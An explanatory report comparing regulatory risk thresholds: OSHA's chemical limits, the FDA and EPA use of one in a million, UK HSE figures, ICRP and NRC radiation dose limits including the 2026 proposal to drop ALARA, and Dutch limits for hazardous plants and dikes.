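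OSHA did not set a lower limit because the Act requires only what is feasible. ISHN's *Critics of new OSHA hex chromium standard plan to sue again*, a trade-press report, says that OSHA proposed a limit of 1 microgram in 2004 but later decided that 5 was the lowest level industry could achieve. Public Citizen, a campaign group that had sued OSHA to make it issue a rule, wanted 0.25. Its *Hexavalent Chromium Standard Falls Short* argued that the risk would fall below 1 in 1,000 only at that level, and that OSHA had given in to industry without changing its estimate of the risk. The figures in the table partly support Public Citizen. A limit of 1 microgram would clearly have left a risk above the benchmark, but even at 0.25 the estimates range from about half the benchmark to more than twice the benchmark.

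Like the chromium limit, the limits for other substances left workers at risk. For limits in force in the 1980s, the National Academies list remaining risks over a working life of 39 in 1,000 for acrylonitrile (a chemical used in plastics), 8 for arsenic, 6.7 for asbestos and between 5 and 16 for benzene. OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to Beryllium* (2017) cut the beryllium limit tenfold. The agency again found the remaining risk significant, and again said it could not show that a lower limit was technologically feasible.

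The benchmark therefore helps determine when OSHA may act, and feasibility determines how strict a limit it sets. When OSHA chooses a limit for a toxic substance, it asks whether the technology to meet it exists and whether the industry can afford it. It doesn't weigh costs against benefits, whereas British employers can refuse a precaution if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. OSHA estimated that the beryllium rule would prevent 90 deaths a year at a yearly cost of $73.9 million, but it did so for information and to satisfy presidential orders.

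### Where one in a million came from

One in a million began as a way to put a number on "no risk" in food. The Delaney Clause, which Congress passed in 1958, barred manufacturers from using any amount of a food additive that caused cancer in animals. This rule was hard to apply to livestock drugs, which can leave traces in meat, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) needed to decide how small a trace could count as none.

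In 1961 Nathan Mantel and W. Ray Bryan published a method for estimating, from animal tests, the dose at which the risk of cancer would be no higher than a very low level, such as the 1 in 100 million they suggested. The FDA proposed that figure in 1973 for traces of carcinogenic drugs in food animals, but relaxed it to 1 in a million after public comments. By 1979 it had adopted a simpler method, based on the assumption that risk falls in proportion to dose. If a dose gives tumours to 10% of the animals, for example, a dose 100,000 times smaller is assumed to carry a risk of 1 in a million. Nobody can check such an estimate directly, because the experiment would need millions of animals.

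The FDA sometimes accepted risks higher than 1 in a million. It allowed a risk of about 1 in 10,000 from industrial chemicals called PCBs in fish, because the contamination was widespread and people benefit from eating fish. It avoided calling that risk insignificant.

### How far the Environmental Protection Agency followed it

After a 1987 court decision on air pollution, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a general policy that a lifetime cancer risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 might be acceptable for the person most exposed. It then aimed to reduce the risk to 1 in a million or less for as many people as possible, as a margin of safety. It repeatedly refused to adopt a single figure for every case because the laws it applies have different purposes.

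The National Academies concluded that in practice EPA almost always required a risk below 1 in 10,000, but almost never one below one in a million. Older decisions were more lenient. A 1988 study by Curtis Travis and Holly Hattemer-Frey, cited by the National Academies, found that 70% of regulated carcinogens still carried an estimated lifetime risk above one in a million after regulation, and 30% a risk above 1 in 10,000. Regulators had accepted risks of 3 in 1,000 near zinc-oxide plants and some lead smelters, and 1 in 1,000 near phosphorus plants.

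The decisions in that study show that one in a million was never a general ceiling, but they came before EPA adopted its policy, so they don't show that EPA ignored it. For benzene, regulators tolerated a high risk to the most exposed person when they expected very few extra cancers in the whole population. HSE's ceiling, by contrast, protects each person however few others share the risk.

### The same figures over different periods

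HSE and EPA both use 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million as their main figures for the public. HSE applies them to the risk of death per year, while EPA applies them to the risk of cancer over a lifetime, which American regulators often take to be 70 years. For workers, HSE and OSHA both use 1 in 1,000, but HSE applies it per year and OSHA applies it over a working lifetime.

| Figure | Risk per year | Risk over the whole period |
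|---|---|---|
| HSE's limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 23 (45 years) |
| OSHA's benchmark | 1 in 45,000 | 1 in 1,000 (45 years) |
| HSE's limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 143 (70 years) |
| Upper end of EPA's range | 1 in 700,000 | 1 in 10,000 (70 years) |
| HSE's broadly acceptable risk | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 14,300 (70 years) |
| Lower end of EPA's range | 1 in 70 million | 1 in 1 million (70 years) |

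Over a working life, HSE's limit for workers allows about 44 times as much risk as OSHA's benchmark. For the public, each HSE figure allows about 70 times as much risk as the matching EPA figure. Korchevskiy warns professionals not to mistake EPA's lifetime figures for yearly ones. A lifetime risk of one in a million is one micromort spread over 70 years, roughly equal to one day's risk of death from accidents and violence in England and Wales.

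The 44-fold difference between the HSE and OSHA figures does not mean that American workers are 44 times safer than British ones, because the figures have different purposes. HSE's is the most risk of death a worker may face from all parts of the job, and employers must normally keep the risk lower. OSHA's is the level of risk at which it may start to regulate a single substance. The chromium rule left a risk of between 1 in 4,500 and about 1 in 1,000 a year, so the highest estimate for this one chemical roughly equals HSE's limit for the whole job.

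The difference is more real for the public. Even the lifetime risk of 3 in 1,000 that American regulators accepted near some smelters is about 1 in 23,000 a year, less than half of HSE's ceiling. The American figures also tend to overstate the risk, since they describe the most exposed person and rest on cautious assumptions about small doses. But each covers only one chemical or one source of pollution, whereas HSE's ceiling covers a whole plant.

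### Is one in a million too strict?

If a chemical exposed all 340 million Americans to a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of death, it would kill about five of them a year. Several writers have argued that regulators could safely ignore risks larger than this. In 1988 the physicist Richard Wilson proposed a lifetime figure of 7 in 100,000, 70 times higher. He based it on natural radiation, which varies from place to place. Wilson said he knew of nobody who chose where to live to keep their radiation dose low, and he took a tenth of the variation as his threshold.

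Comparisons like Wilson's assume that people who do nothing about a risk have accepted it, when they may not know about it. Finkel and Johnson asked people directly, in two surveys with 1,350 participants in total. In one, participants said what lifetime risk of death from an involuntary exposure was too small to think about, and what risk was so large that they would object on ethical grounds to facing it. The typical answers were 1 in 770,000 and 1 in 570. In the other survey, on the cost of regulation, the typical answers were that $25 a year was too little to matter and $775 a year was intolerable.

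The first answer is close to one in a million, which suggests that the FDA's figure matches what many Americans regard as negligible, although nobody had surveyed them when the FDA chose it. The second answer falls between OSHA's benchmark and the risk that remained under its chromium rule. HSE's ceiling for the public adds up to 1 in 143 over 70 years, four times the risk that the typical participant called intolerable. This comparison is rough because the survey asked about a consumer product and HSE expects few people to live at its ceiling for long.

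Finkel and Johnson wanted regulators to use such thresholds alongside total costs and lives saved. Their example was a policy that would remove a 1 in 100 risk of death from 1,000 people and cost 100 million others $1 each. It would save ten lives for $100 million, and they said that conventional cost-benefit analysis would reject it. By the survey's standards, though, the policy would spare the 1,000 people an intolerable risk at a trivial cost to each of the others.

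The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette (2024) welcomed the project in *Finkel, Johnson, and empirical elicitations of risk magnitudes* but questioned whether the participants understood the numbers. After a short lesson on probability, 30% of those in the risk survey could not answer any of four elementary questions, and only 27% answered three or four correctly. Their answers also varied widely. "One in a million" is an everyday phrase for a rare event, so some participants may have chosen a number near it without a clear idea of its size.

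Her other main objection was that people cannot judge one small risk without knowing how many others they face. Finkel and Johnson had reminded participants that hazards add up but asked about only one product. Shrader-Frechette cites an estimate that the median American's body contains 1,800 toxic chemicals. If each carried a lifetime risk of one in a million and the risks simply added up, the total would be about 1 in 560, almost exactly what the typical participant called intolerable. The real total could be much lower or higher, because many of these chemicals may not cause cancer at such doses, while others may carry larger risks or make each other more harmful.

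Shrader-Frechette also reports that four carcinogens (arsenic, acrylamide, benzene and the pesticide DDT) give 83 million Americans a cancer risk above 1 in 1,000. This is weaker evidence that a limit of one in a million is too lenient, because four chemicals that each met that limit would add up to a risk of only 4 in a million. If her figure is right, people's exposure to these four is far above what the limit would allow. By her count, about 95% of the 86,718 toxic chemicals registered in the United States were still untested in 2024, so regulators cannot tell whether most of them meet the limit.

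## Radiation dose limits and the duty to go below them

Regulators set yearly limits on radiation dose, but the main harm they guard against is cancer, and the risk of cancer depends on the dose a person accumulates over decades. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of specialists, recommends limits that many national regulators adopt. In 1977 it justified its limit for workers by comparing one year's risk with the risk in other jobs. In 1990 it considered the risk over a whole working life and lowered the limit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept the older limit and a duty to hold doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA). In July 2026 it proposed to keep the limit and remove the duty.

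The millisievert (mSv) is a unit of radiation dose, adjusted for the type of radiation and the organs it reaches. American rules use the rem, which equals 10 mSv.

### The comparison with safe industries

In Publication 26 (1977), the ICRP recommended that no worker receive more than 50 mSv a year. It compared radiation work with jobs that had a good safety record, meaning an average yearly death rate below 1 in 10,000. It put the risk of fatal cancer at about 1% per sievert (1,000 mSv), so each year at the full limit carried a risk of 1 in 2,000, five times the highest rate it counted as safe.

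By this comparison, radiation work as a whole was still about as safe as other safe work, because the average worker received about a tenth of the limit or less, which meant a risk of 1 in 20,000 a year. The argument therefore relied from the start on employers keeping most doses far below 50 mSv, and it did not show that a career at the limit would be as safe.

The ICRP thought that a risk of between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 a year was likely to be acceptable for the public. At a risk of 1% per sievert, the top of that range corresponds to a dose of 1 mSv a year.

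### Why yearly doses add up

High doses of radiation kill enough cells to damage the skin or other tissues. This damage occurs only above a threshold dose, so a limit set below the threshold prevents it. Radiation can also cause cancer, and a larger dose makes cancer more likely but no more severe. *1990 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (ICRP Publication 60) presumed that even small doses may do some harm. On that assumption, a limit could not prevent every cancer, so the ICRP also wanted employers to take all reasonable steps to reduce the number.

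The linear no-threshold model makes this presumption exact. It assumes that the added risk of cancer is proportional to dose, all the way down to zero. If a person receives doses *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on in successive years, then

added risk of fatal cancer = *k* × (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ)

where *k* is the risk per sievert. In 1990 the ICRP put *k* at 4% for adult workers and 5% for the whole population, which includes children. Only the total dose matters in this formula. Ten years at 5 mSv carry the same risk as one year at 50 mSv, and a dose received at 20 still counts at 60.

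Suppose there were a threshold of 10 mSv a year, below which radiation did no harm. Somebody who received 9 mSv every year for 45 years would then have no added risk, whereas the linear model gives them an added risk of 1.6%. A yearly limit below the threshold would make people safe, and there would be no reason to reduce doses further.

Counting cancers has not settled whether low doses cause harm. Among survivors of the atomic bombs, the risk of solid cancers rises in proportion to dose from about 100 mSv upwards, but below that level chance variation hides any effect. If 10,000 people each received 10 mSv, the linear no-threshold model would predict 5 extra cancer deaths. About 2,000 of the 10,000 would die of solid cancers anyway, and that number could easily be 40 higher or lower by chance.

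The NRC reviewed the evidence again for its 2026 proposal, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*. It noted that cells repair damaged DNA and may adapt to low doses, so the model could overstate the risk. But it found no alternative that scientists agreed on and regulators could use. It also cited a 2020 analysis that concluded any threshold for cancer would be no higher than 10 mSv, a fifth of the yearly limit for workers.

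### A working life at each limit

By 1990 the ICRP's estimate of the risk per sievert had roughly quadrupled, after researchers followed the atomic-bomb survivors for longer and revised their estimated doses. A year at 50 mSv now carried a risk of 1 in 500, twice HSE's limit for workers. The ICRP also began judging the limit by what would happen to somebody who received the same dose every year from 18 to 65, rather than by a single year.

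The table shows the results for a slightly shorter working life of 45 years, the period OSHA uses for chemicals. It combines the ICRP's figure of 4% per sievert with HSE's estimate that a death from radiation takes away about 15 years of life.

| Dose each year | Total dose | Chance of fatal cancer | Average loss of life per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mSv | 0.45 Sv | 1.8% (1 in 56) | 0.3 years |
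| 20 mSv | 0.90 Sv | 3.5% (1 in 28) | 0.5 years |
| 30 mSv | 1.35 Sv | 5.3% (1 in 19) | 0.8 years |
| 50 mSv | 2.25 Sv | 8.6% (1 in 12) | 1.3 years |

The average loss of lifespan is small because most workers lose none. A higher dose increases the number of deaths without making each one come much earlier. Most deaths occur in retirement because the risk peaks long after exposure ends.

Besides deaths, the ICRP counted non-fatal cancers and severe hereditary disorders, weighted by how serious they are. Including these raised its measure of harm to workers from 4% to 5.6% per sievert.

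The ICRP judged that 50 mSv every year was probably too much. It wanted to keep the dose over a full working life to about 1 sievert, which a worker would reach after 50 years at 20 mSv a year. It therefore recommended an average of 20 mSv a year over five years, or 100 mSv in total, with no more than 50 mSv in any one year. An employer could allow a worker a higher dose in one year, for a difficult repair for example, but would have to keep that worker's dose lower in the other years.

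The 3.5% total risk at 20 mSv is below the 4.4% that HSE's limit for workers allows over the same period, but it is 35 times OSHA's benchmark of 1 in 1,000 for a single chemical. The ICRP treated its lower limit as the most it would tolerate and expected employers to keep doses below it.

### Why the United States kept 50 millisieverts

The NRC revised its rules in 1991, mostly to follow the ICRP's 1977 recommendations. It adopted the ICRP's newer limit of 1 mSv a year for the public but left the limit for workers at 50 mSv. The NRC's 2026 account gives "regulatory experience" as the only reason. That experience presumably included seeing that few workers came near the limit.

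At typical doses, though not at the 1991 limit as the same account claims, a worker's risk of dying from radiation is roughly equal to the risk of death in other industries. At about 1.6 mSv a year, a radiation worker's risk would match the average American worker's risk of a fatal accident in 1984 (0.29% over 45 years). At about 10 mSv, it would match the risk in the most dangerous industries (1.86%), and at the limit of 50 mSv, it would be more than four times as high as in those industries.

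The NRC has since rejected proposals to raise or lower the limit. In 2012, the commissioners refused to let the staff develop a case for a lower limit for workers. They let the staff continue with other revisions, but most commenters doubted that the safety benefits would justify the cost, and the NRC abandoned that work in 2016.

Three petitions in 2015 asked the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to raise the limit for workers to 100 mSv, give the public the same limit and drop the requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), on the theory that low doses are good for people. The NRC rejected them in 2021 for lack of evidence. In response to the complaint that ALARA was too expensive, it said that employers only had to take reasonable measures and did not have to reach the lowest dose possible.

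### The proposal to remove ALARA

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model and ALARA, as part of a plan to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. He also ordered it to consider "determinate" limits, under which an employer would have to do little more than show that doses were below the limit.

The NRC rejected a system based only on such limits, because such a system would need a known threshold for cancer and there isn't one. It kept the linear model and the yearly limits of 50 mSv for workers and 1 mSv for the public. But it proposed to remove ALARA from its rules and require a "graded approach to dose management", in which precautions increase as doses get closer to the limit.

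The NRC's examples for workers begin at an expected dose of 1 mSv a year, at which the employer must provide training. At 5 mSv, the employer must monitor each worker's dose. The next example is the 50 mSv limit, which the employer can exceed only through a special procedure. Most of these requirements already existed, and the NRC left any further steps between 5 and 50 mSv to later guidance.

The planned guidance would let employers weigh the costs of extra precautions against their benefits. The NRC values a dose reduction of one person-rem (10 mSv to one person, or 1 mSv to each of ten) at $5,200, in 2014 dollars. At the risk estimate it uses elsewhere in the proposal, that is about $10 million per death prevented. If shielding would spare a repair crew a total of 100 mSv, it would be worth $52,000, and an employer could refuse to install it if it cost $60,000. Under the British version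 of the duty, the employer could refuse only if the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

The NRC's main complaint about ALARA is that it has no clear stopping point. It explained that employers who feared enforcement had come to think they should take any available measure to cut doses, however little it achieved, even though the word "reasonably" in theory sets a limit. The amounts they were willing to spend varied widely and were generally well above $5,200 per person-rem. The NRC also worried that inspectors could enforce such a vague duty inconsistently.

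NRC chairman Nieh makes a similar case in the undated article *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era*. Nieh argues that designers of new reactors should know exactly what the regulator expects, and denies that the change would lower safety standards.

A cost test like the NRC's could also work within ALARA. If the problem is that nobody knows what "reasonably" means, the NRC could keep the duty and publish a definition of the word based on its $5,200 figure. The agency considered clarifying the principle but concluded that this would not solve the problem permanently.

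### Looser rules for the public

The proposal would keep the public's limit at 1 mSv a year, but any operator could ask for a higher one. The present rules allow requests for up to 5 mSv a year, and the proposal would remove that maximum. The NRC says it would probably approve higher limits outside a site only for a short time or where few people were affected.

The NRC would also raise a separate threshold for radioactive releases from 0.1 to 0.25 mSv a year. The new threshold is more than ten times the 0.02 mSv target that the UK government criticised as excessively cautious. The NRC calculates that 70 years of exposure at the old threshold carries a risk of fatal cancer of about 1 in 2,900, compared with about 1 in 1,100 at the new one. An operator whose releases exceeded the new threshold would have to report them every year and consider reducing them. If the reductions cost too much,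 the operator could propose a higher threshold for itself, as long as it was below the dose limit for the public.

Few operators seem to need this higher threshold for releases into the air. EPA once studied such releases from 412 facilities and found that most exposed nobody to more than 0.01 mSv a year, and none exposed anyone to more than 0.1 mSv. The NRC argues that the present threshold is too cautious and that the change would reduce paperwork.

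The NRC describes the risk at the public's limit as very low. Seventy years at 1 mSv a year would add 0.35 percentage points to a lifetime risk of fatal cancer of about 20%. But 0.35% is 1 in 286, which is 35 times the upper end of EPA's usual range and twice the risk that the typical participant in Finkel and Johnson's survey called intolerable. At the current estimate of 5% per sievert, 1 mSv a year carries a yearly risk of 1 in 20,000, five times the highest yearly risk the ICRP thought likely to be acceptable in 1977. The NRC argues more convincingly that hardly anybody would receive that large a dose. Operators calculate doses for an imaginary neighbour with the highest plausible exposure, so real neighbours receive less.

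### Using up the dose from earlier years

The proposal would also let employers exceed some yearly limits for workers. An employer could take the 250 mSv allowed over the last five years, at 50 mSv a year, subtract what the worker had received, and use the remainder for a planned job. The worker could not receive more than 100 mSv in any one year. Somebody who had received 10 mSv in each of the previous four years would have 210 mSv left, so the employer could authorise the full 100 mSv. The worker's total for the five years would then be 140 mSv, compared with the ICRP's recommended limit of 100 mSv.

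The employer would have to approve the dose in writing beforehand and tell the worker about the risks. Minors and women who had declared a pregnancy could not take part. For unplanned doses above the limit, the proposal would replace the existing reporting criteria with an assessment of the person's dose over five years.

The NRC defends the extension with the linear model. It says that because cancer risk depends on the total dose, yearly limits are "essentially fractionated lifetime totals" and do not mark the point where danger begins. A worker who received little in earlier years has run less risk than the limit allowed, and can safely receive more now. The ICRP made a related point in 1990, saying that harm depends on dose accumulated over many years and that rigid yearly controls would be too restrictive.

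This reasoning is correct that a year at 100 mSv after several years of low doses need not bring a worker's total above what the yearly limits would have allowed. But it treats the unused part of past limits as dose that the employer may still give the worker. Under the extension, a single busy year could remove some of the lasting benefit that the worker gained from low doses under ALARA.

The NRC's reasoning also suggests that somebody should track the lifetime total. The rules already contain a procedure that does this. It allows up to twice the yearly limit in exceptional circumstances, but the extra dose over a person's life may not exceed five times the yearly limit, and the employer must first establish the worker's full exposure history. No employer has reported using the procedure since 1991, which the NRC attributes to the paperwork. The new extension would look back only five years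 and would have no lifetime cap.

### Would doses rise?

The Department of Energy, which regulates its own nuclear sites, had already dropped ALARA in January 2026. The American Nuclear Society's *Don't scrap ALARA—modernize it* notes that the department adopted no direct replacement and cited "economic and operational burdens" as part of its reason. As its title suggests, the article favors reforming the principle. The NRC's proposal is more cautious than the department's decision because it would replace ALARA with specific requirements.

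Critics worry mainly that doses will gradually rise. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, warns that people near nuclear sites could receive more radiation than they do now. The NRC told the Associated Press that it expects the remaining standards and industry practice to prevent this (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). Nieh expected little change at existing large reactors and thought companies designing smaller ones would benefit most.

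Employers could keep their current programmes, and many probably would, at least for a while. But the NRC says that efforts "generally founded on ALARA practices" are why workers rarely receive more than a small fraction of the limit, and that employers spend too much on those efforts. Some doses will presumably rise if employers cut spending on protection, though doses might stay where they are if the savings come only from paperwork.

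The NRC expects the rule to save industry and regulators about $10.5 million a year. At the NRC's value of $5,200 per person-rem, an increase in collective dose of about 2,000 person-rem a year would cancel out those savings and cause about one extra death from cancer for each year it lasted. An extra 1 mSv a year for each of 20,000 people would produce that increase. The estimate of savings leaves out benefits that the NRC could not quantify, which might be larger if the rule led to more reactors.

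The Breakthrough Institute's *Why Modernization of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Radiation Protection Framework Requires Coordination* raises another objection. It describes a legitimate opportunity to update the rules but argues that the government should coordinate the changes across federal law. For example, EPA leaves the regulation of radioactive releases into the air to the NRC because it found that the NRC's rules gave the public an "ample margin of safety". EPA made that finding when the threshold for releases was 0.1 mSv.

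The public had until 31 August 2026 to comment on the proposal, according to the National Law Review (2026). In July the NRC expected to finish the rule within months, but it does not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

### Whether the limit can stand alone

A yearly limit does not need a duty to go lower if people would accept the total risk from a lifetime at the limit. On the NRC's own model, the limit for American workers does not meet that condition. A lifetime of work at the limit carries an 8.6% chance of dying from the job, which few people would call acceptable and which the ICRP rejected in 1990.

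Uncertainty about low doses is a good reason to doubt the value of reducing a dose from 0.2 to 0.1 mSv, but it doesn't justify a limit of 50 mSv a year. A 45-year career at that limit adds up to 2,250 mSv, more than twenty times the level at which the risk becomes detectable among the atomic-bomb survivors. The survivors received their doses all at once, and the same dose spread over decades may do less harm, but 2,250 mSv is still far above the range where the harm is in doubt.

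The graded approach might not prevent workers from spending a career at the limit, although the NRC can reply that nobody does so now and that the approach will keep it that way. The proposal defines the purpose of the approach as keeping doses within the limit. For the public, it states that reducing doses below the limit is not necessary in itself and only provides a margin against exceeding it. An employer whose workers all received 40 mSv a year would meet the approach's purpose, although each worker would have a 7% chance of a fatal cancer after 45 years. The cost test might require the employer to reduce doses further, but it would be in guidance, and employers could propose another method.

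Employers sometimes keep each worker below the dose limit by dividing a job among more people, which spreads the risk without reducing it. A limit on individual dose can't prevent this, but the duty to reduce the total dose gives employers a reason to install shielding or use a robot instead.

A regulator that wanted to rely on the limit alone could set a much lower one. The limit would have to be about 5.6 mSv a year to keep the risk over 45 years to 1%, or about 0.56 mSv a year to meet OSHA's benchmark of 1 in 1,000. The lower figure is roughly a fifth of what the average person in Britain receives each year from all sources. Limits that low could prevent people from doing occasional repairs in highly radioactive places, even if their doses over a career were small. A high limit with a duty to go below it permits such work without allowing workers to receive high doses every year.

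A cap on each worker's lifetime dose would allow the same flexibility and fit the NRC's view of yearly limits as shares of a lifetime total. The NRC objects that lifetime exposure is impractical to measure, though its procedure for exceptional doses already requires employers to determine it. But employers could get around a lifetime cap by replacing workers, so it would not remove the need to reduce the total dose across all workers.

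## Dutch limits for floods and hazardous plants

The Netherlands sets legal limits on the yearly risk of death from hazardous plants and floods. The limit for homes near a hazardous plant is 1 in a million, the level HSE calls broadly acceptable. The limit for people who live behind dikes is 1 in 100,000, which the government aims to achieve everywhere by 2050. Over 80 years, the plant limit adds up to a 0.008% risk of death and the flood limit to 0.08%.

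### One in a million near a plant

The plant limit dates from a 1989 government policy paper. In *Nuchter omgaan met risico's* (2003), the Dutch institute for public health and the environment (RIVM) described the aim as equal protection. Nobody was to face a yearly risk above 1 in a million from major accidents, toxic substances or radiation, so that industry could not shift its dangers onto people living nearby.

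A 2004 decree made the limit binding for houses, schools, hospitals and large offices near plants. Roels, Verweij and colleagues explain in *Gezondheid en veiligheid in de Omgevingswet* (2014) that analysts calculate the risk for an imaginary person who stays at one spot day and night, unprotected, and never flees. People who live near a plant therefore run a lower risk than the calculated one.

The usual derivation of the figure starts from the age at which people are least likely to die, about 10 to 14. Their "natural" risk of death is roughly 1 in 10,000 a year, and a hazard may add no more than 1% to it, which gives 1 in a million. According to Statistics Netherlands' *Teenage mortality dramatically down since 1970s* (2013), about 50 girls aged 10 to 15 died each year between 2002 and 2011, the lowest rate among teenagers. This is close to the assumed 1 in 10,000, but it includes road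 accidents, so the strictly natural rate is lower. Teenage mortality has fallen by 75% since the 1970s, and a limit tied to children's death rates would presumably have fallen too.

The derivation gives no reason for setting the share at 1% rather than 5%. Roels and colleagues call the choice of limit pragmatic. A 1984 policy on liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) had already set a risk level by weighing the interests at stake, including the need for land. Officials may therefore have chosen the figure for other reasons and then used the 1% argument to justify it.

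The 1989 policy also set a lower level, below which a risk counted as negligible. Parliament dropped it a few years later, on the grounds that the duty to keep risks as low as reasonably achievable would reduce them anyway. But Roels and colleagues report that this duty never took concrete form, and that demand for land encouraged building right up to the limit. The limit, meant to mark where risk became unacceptable, thus became the accepted standard. This gives some support to those who expect American radiation doses to rise if the NRC removes the same duty.

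The limit applies to each plant, pipeline or transport route separately. The government assumed that nobody would be exposed to more than ten of them, which would keep the total below 1 in 100,000 a year, but it set no limit on the total. The Health Council of the Netherlands' *Risk is more than just a number* (1996) warned that such risks can add up to an intolerable total.

In 2003 at least 37,000 people still lived with a risk above the limit, 14,000 of them near LPG stations and 19,000 near airports. The government planned to make the LPG stations meet the limit by 2010. It instead legalised the higher risk near airports, with a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year.

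### Ten times the deaths, a hundred times rarer

For accidents that kill many people at once, the Dutch guideline for a plant is

yearly chance of an accident with *n* or more deaths ≤ 1/(1,000 × *n*²)

An accident with at least 10 deaths should happen no more than once in 100,000 years, one with 100 deaths no more than once in 10 million years, and one with 1,000 deaths no more than once in a billion years. Ten times the deaths therefore requires a chance 100 times smaller, compared with ten times smaller in HSE's withdrawn guidance. The extra factor of ten reflects public aversion to large accidents, according to TU Delft's *Safety Standards*.

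For accidents killing 50 people, the Dutch formula sets a limit of 1 in 2.5 million a year, 500 times stricter than the 1 in 5,000 at which Britain's HSE calls the risk intolerable. Yet *Tolerable or Acceptable* (Ale, 2005) found that the two countries ended up with very similar risk levels and land use, because their figures have different legal meanings.

The Dutch figure is only a guideline because a strict limit would have cost tens of billions of euros and affected 89,000 homes in 150 building projects, according to a government estimate in 2002. Local authorities could exceed the guideline if they justified the decision. A broader planning law replaced the 2004 decree in January 2024. It keeps the limit for individuals, but for groups it focuses on zones where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could endanger people inside buildings.

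### Van Dantzig's calculation of the best dike height

On 1 February 1953 a storm surge broke through the dikes in the southwest of the Netherlands. It killed more than 1,800 people, flooded over 150,000 hectares and destroyed about 9,000 buildings. To prevent another such disaster, the government appointed a Delta Commission, whose advisers included the mathematician David van Dantzig.

Engineers had traditionally built dikes to withstand the highest flood on record. But measurements at Hook of Holland, on the coast near Rotterdam, showed no sign of a highest possible flood, only that higher ones were rarer. In *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, van Dantzig (1956) adopted the estimate that every extra 75 cm of water was ten times less likely. Since no dike could be perfectly safe, he looked for the height that would minimize the combined cost of the dike and future floods.

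Suppose the sea has a yearly chance *p*₀ of rising above the level the present dikes can hold. If engineers raise them by *X* metres, the chance falls to

*p* = *p*₀e^(−*αX*)

where *α* measures how quickly high water becomes rarer. Van Dantzig assumed that any flood would destroy everything in the polder (the low-lying land inside the dikes), worth *V* guilders, and that people would repair the dikes within a year. The expected loss is then *pV* every year.

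To add up these losses, he treated them as an insurance problem and asked how much money the country would have to invest now, at an interest rate *r*, to pay for them all:

*L* = *pV* + *pV*/(1 + *r*) + *pV*/(1 + *r*)² + … ≈ *pV*/*r*

At a 4% discount rate, equal yearly losses that continue forever count as much as 25 years of those losses without discounting, and a loss 80 years from now counts about 4% as much as the same loss today.

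Raising the dikes costs a fixed sum plus *k* guilders per metre. The best height is the one at which a further centimetre would cost exactly as much as it saves, which happens when *αL* = *k*. The best yearly chance of a flood is therefore

*p* = *rk*/(*αV*)

The more valuable the land, the safer it should be. Expensive dikes and high interest rates both justify a greater risk.

Van Dantzig then made two corrections. The polder's wealth would grow at some rate *g*, so he replaced *r* with *r* − *g*. With 4% interest and 2% growth, future losses count for 50 years' worth instead of 25. The dikes would also sink relative to the sea, by perhaps 70 cm a century, which makes the chance of a flood grow at a rate *β*. He assumed that engineers would restore the lost height every *T* years. Adding up the losses within one such period, and then over all later periods, gives

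*L* = *pV* × [1 − e^(−(*r* − *g* − *β*)*T*)]/(*r* − *g* − *β*) × 1/[1 − e^(−(*r* − *g*)*T*)]

where *p* is the chance of a flood just after the dikes are raised.

With some of van Dantzig's more cautious figures, the simpler formula gives an optimal flood risk of about 1 in 31,000 a year. These figures are land worth 10 billion guilders, a cost of 42 million guilders per metre of added dike height, an *α* of 2.6 and interest 2 percentage points above growth. If the present dikes hold 4.25 metres of water and have a 0.38% chance of failing each year, engineers should raise them by 1.8 metres, to about 6.1 metres. With the most pessimistic value for every constant, van Dantzig reached 6.73 metres, and he thought about 6 metres was reasonable.

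These calculations do not include loss of life. Van Dantzig considered doubling *V* to account for it, which would value each life lost in 1953 at about a million guilders and raise the dikes by only about 27 cm. He thought that value far too high for a general norm, but also that any acceptable value would add so little height that people would find it offensive. He left the choice to the authorities. He also doubted that the safety of later generations should depend so heavily on the interest rate at one arbitrary moment.

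The commission chose a lower standard for Holland, the densely populated west, based on a water level of 5 metres. According to *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, van Dantzig thought the level too low, and later calculations confirmed this. The economist Eijgenraam, in *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas*, also found a mistake in the original solution. That solution restores the same chance of a flood each time engineers raise the dikes. In a growing economy, however, they should lower the chance of a flood over time to keep the expected yearly loss roughly steady. The value of the land behind the dikes had grown about sevenfold since the 1960s, while the standards had stayed the same. In 2008 a second Delta Commission proposed making all the standards ten times stricter.

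### What a return period means over a lifetime

The old standards required each dike to withstand a water level with a given return period, the average time between occurrences. A level with a return period of 1,250 years has a 1 in 1,250 chance of being exceeded in any given year, including the year after it was last exceeded.

| Area | Yearly chance of exceeding the level | Chance over 80 years |
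|---|---|---|
| Coast of North and South Holland | 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% |
| Other coasts | 1 in 4,000 | 2.0% |
| Between coast and rivers | 1 in 2,000 | 3.9% |
| Most river areas | 1 in 1,250 | 6.2% |
| Part of the Meuse in Limburg | 1 in 500 | 15% |
| Rest of the Meuse in Limburg | 1 in 250 | 27% |

Water above the level doesn't always cause a flood, because some can run over a dike without breaking it. A dike can also collapse when the water is below its crest. The textbook chapter *Derivation of new safety standards in the Netherlands* reports that around 2014, analysts put the chance of failure in large parts of the country at about 1 in 100 a year, mainly because of weaknesses in the soil. At that rate, the chance of a flood within 80 years is 55%. Since 2017 the law has therefore limited the chance of an actual flood.

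### From the chance of a flood to the chance of dying

Most people survive a flood, so a resident's risk of death is much lower than the chance that the dike fails:

yearly risk of death = yearly chance of a flood × chance of dying if it happens

TU Delft uses 10% as a cautious figure for the chance that a person dies if a flood happens. To keep the risk of death at 1 in 100,000 a year, the yearly chance of a flood can then be no higher than 1 in 10,000. Where only 1% would die, a flood chance of 1 in 1,000 meets the same limit. A deep polder, where the water would rise higher, can therefore need a stronger dike than a shallow one.

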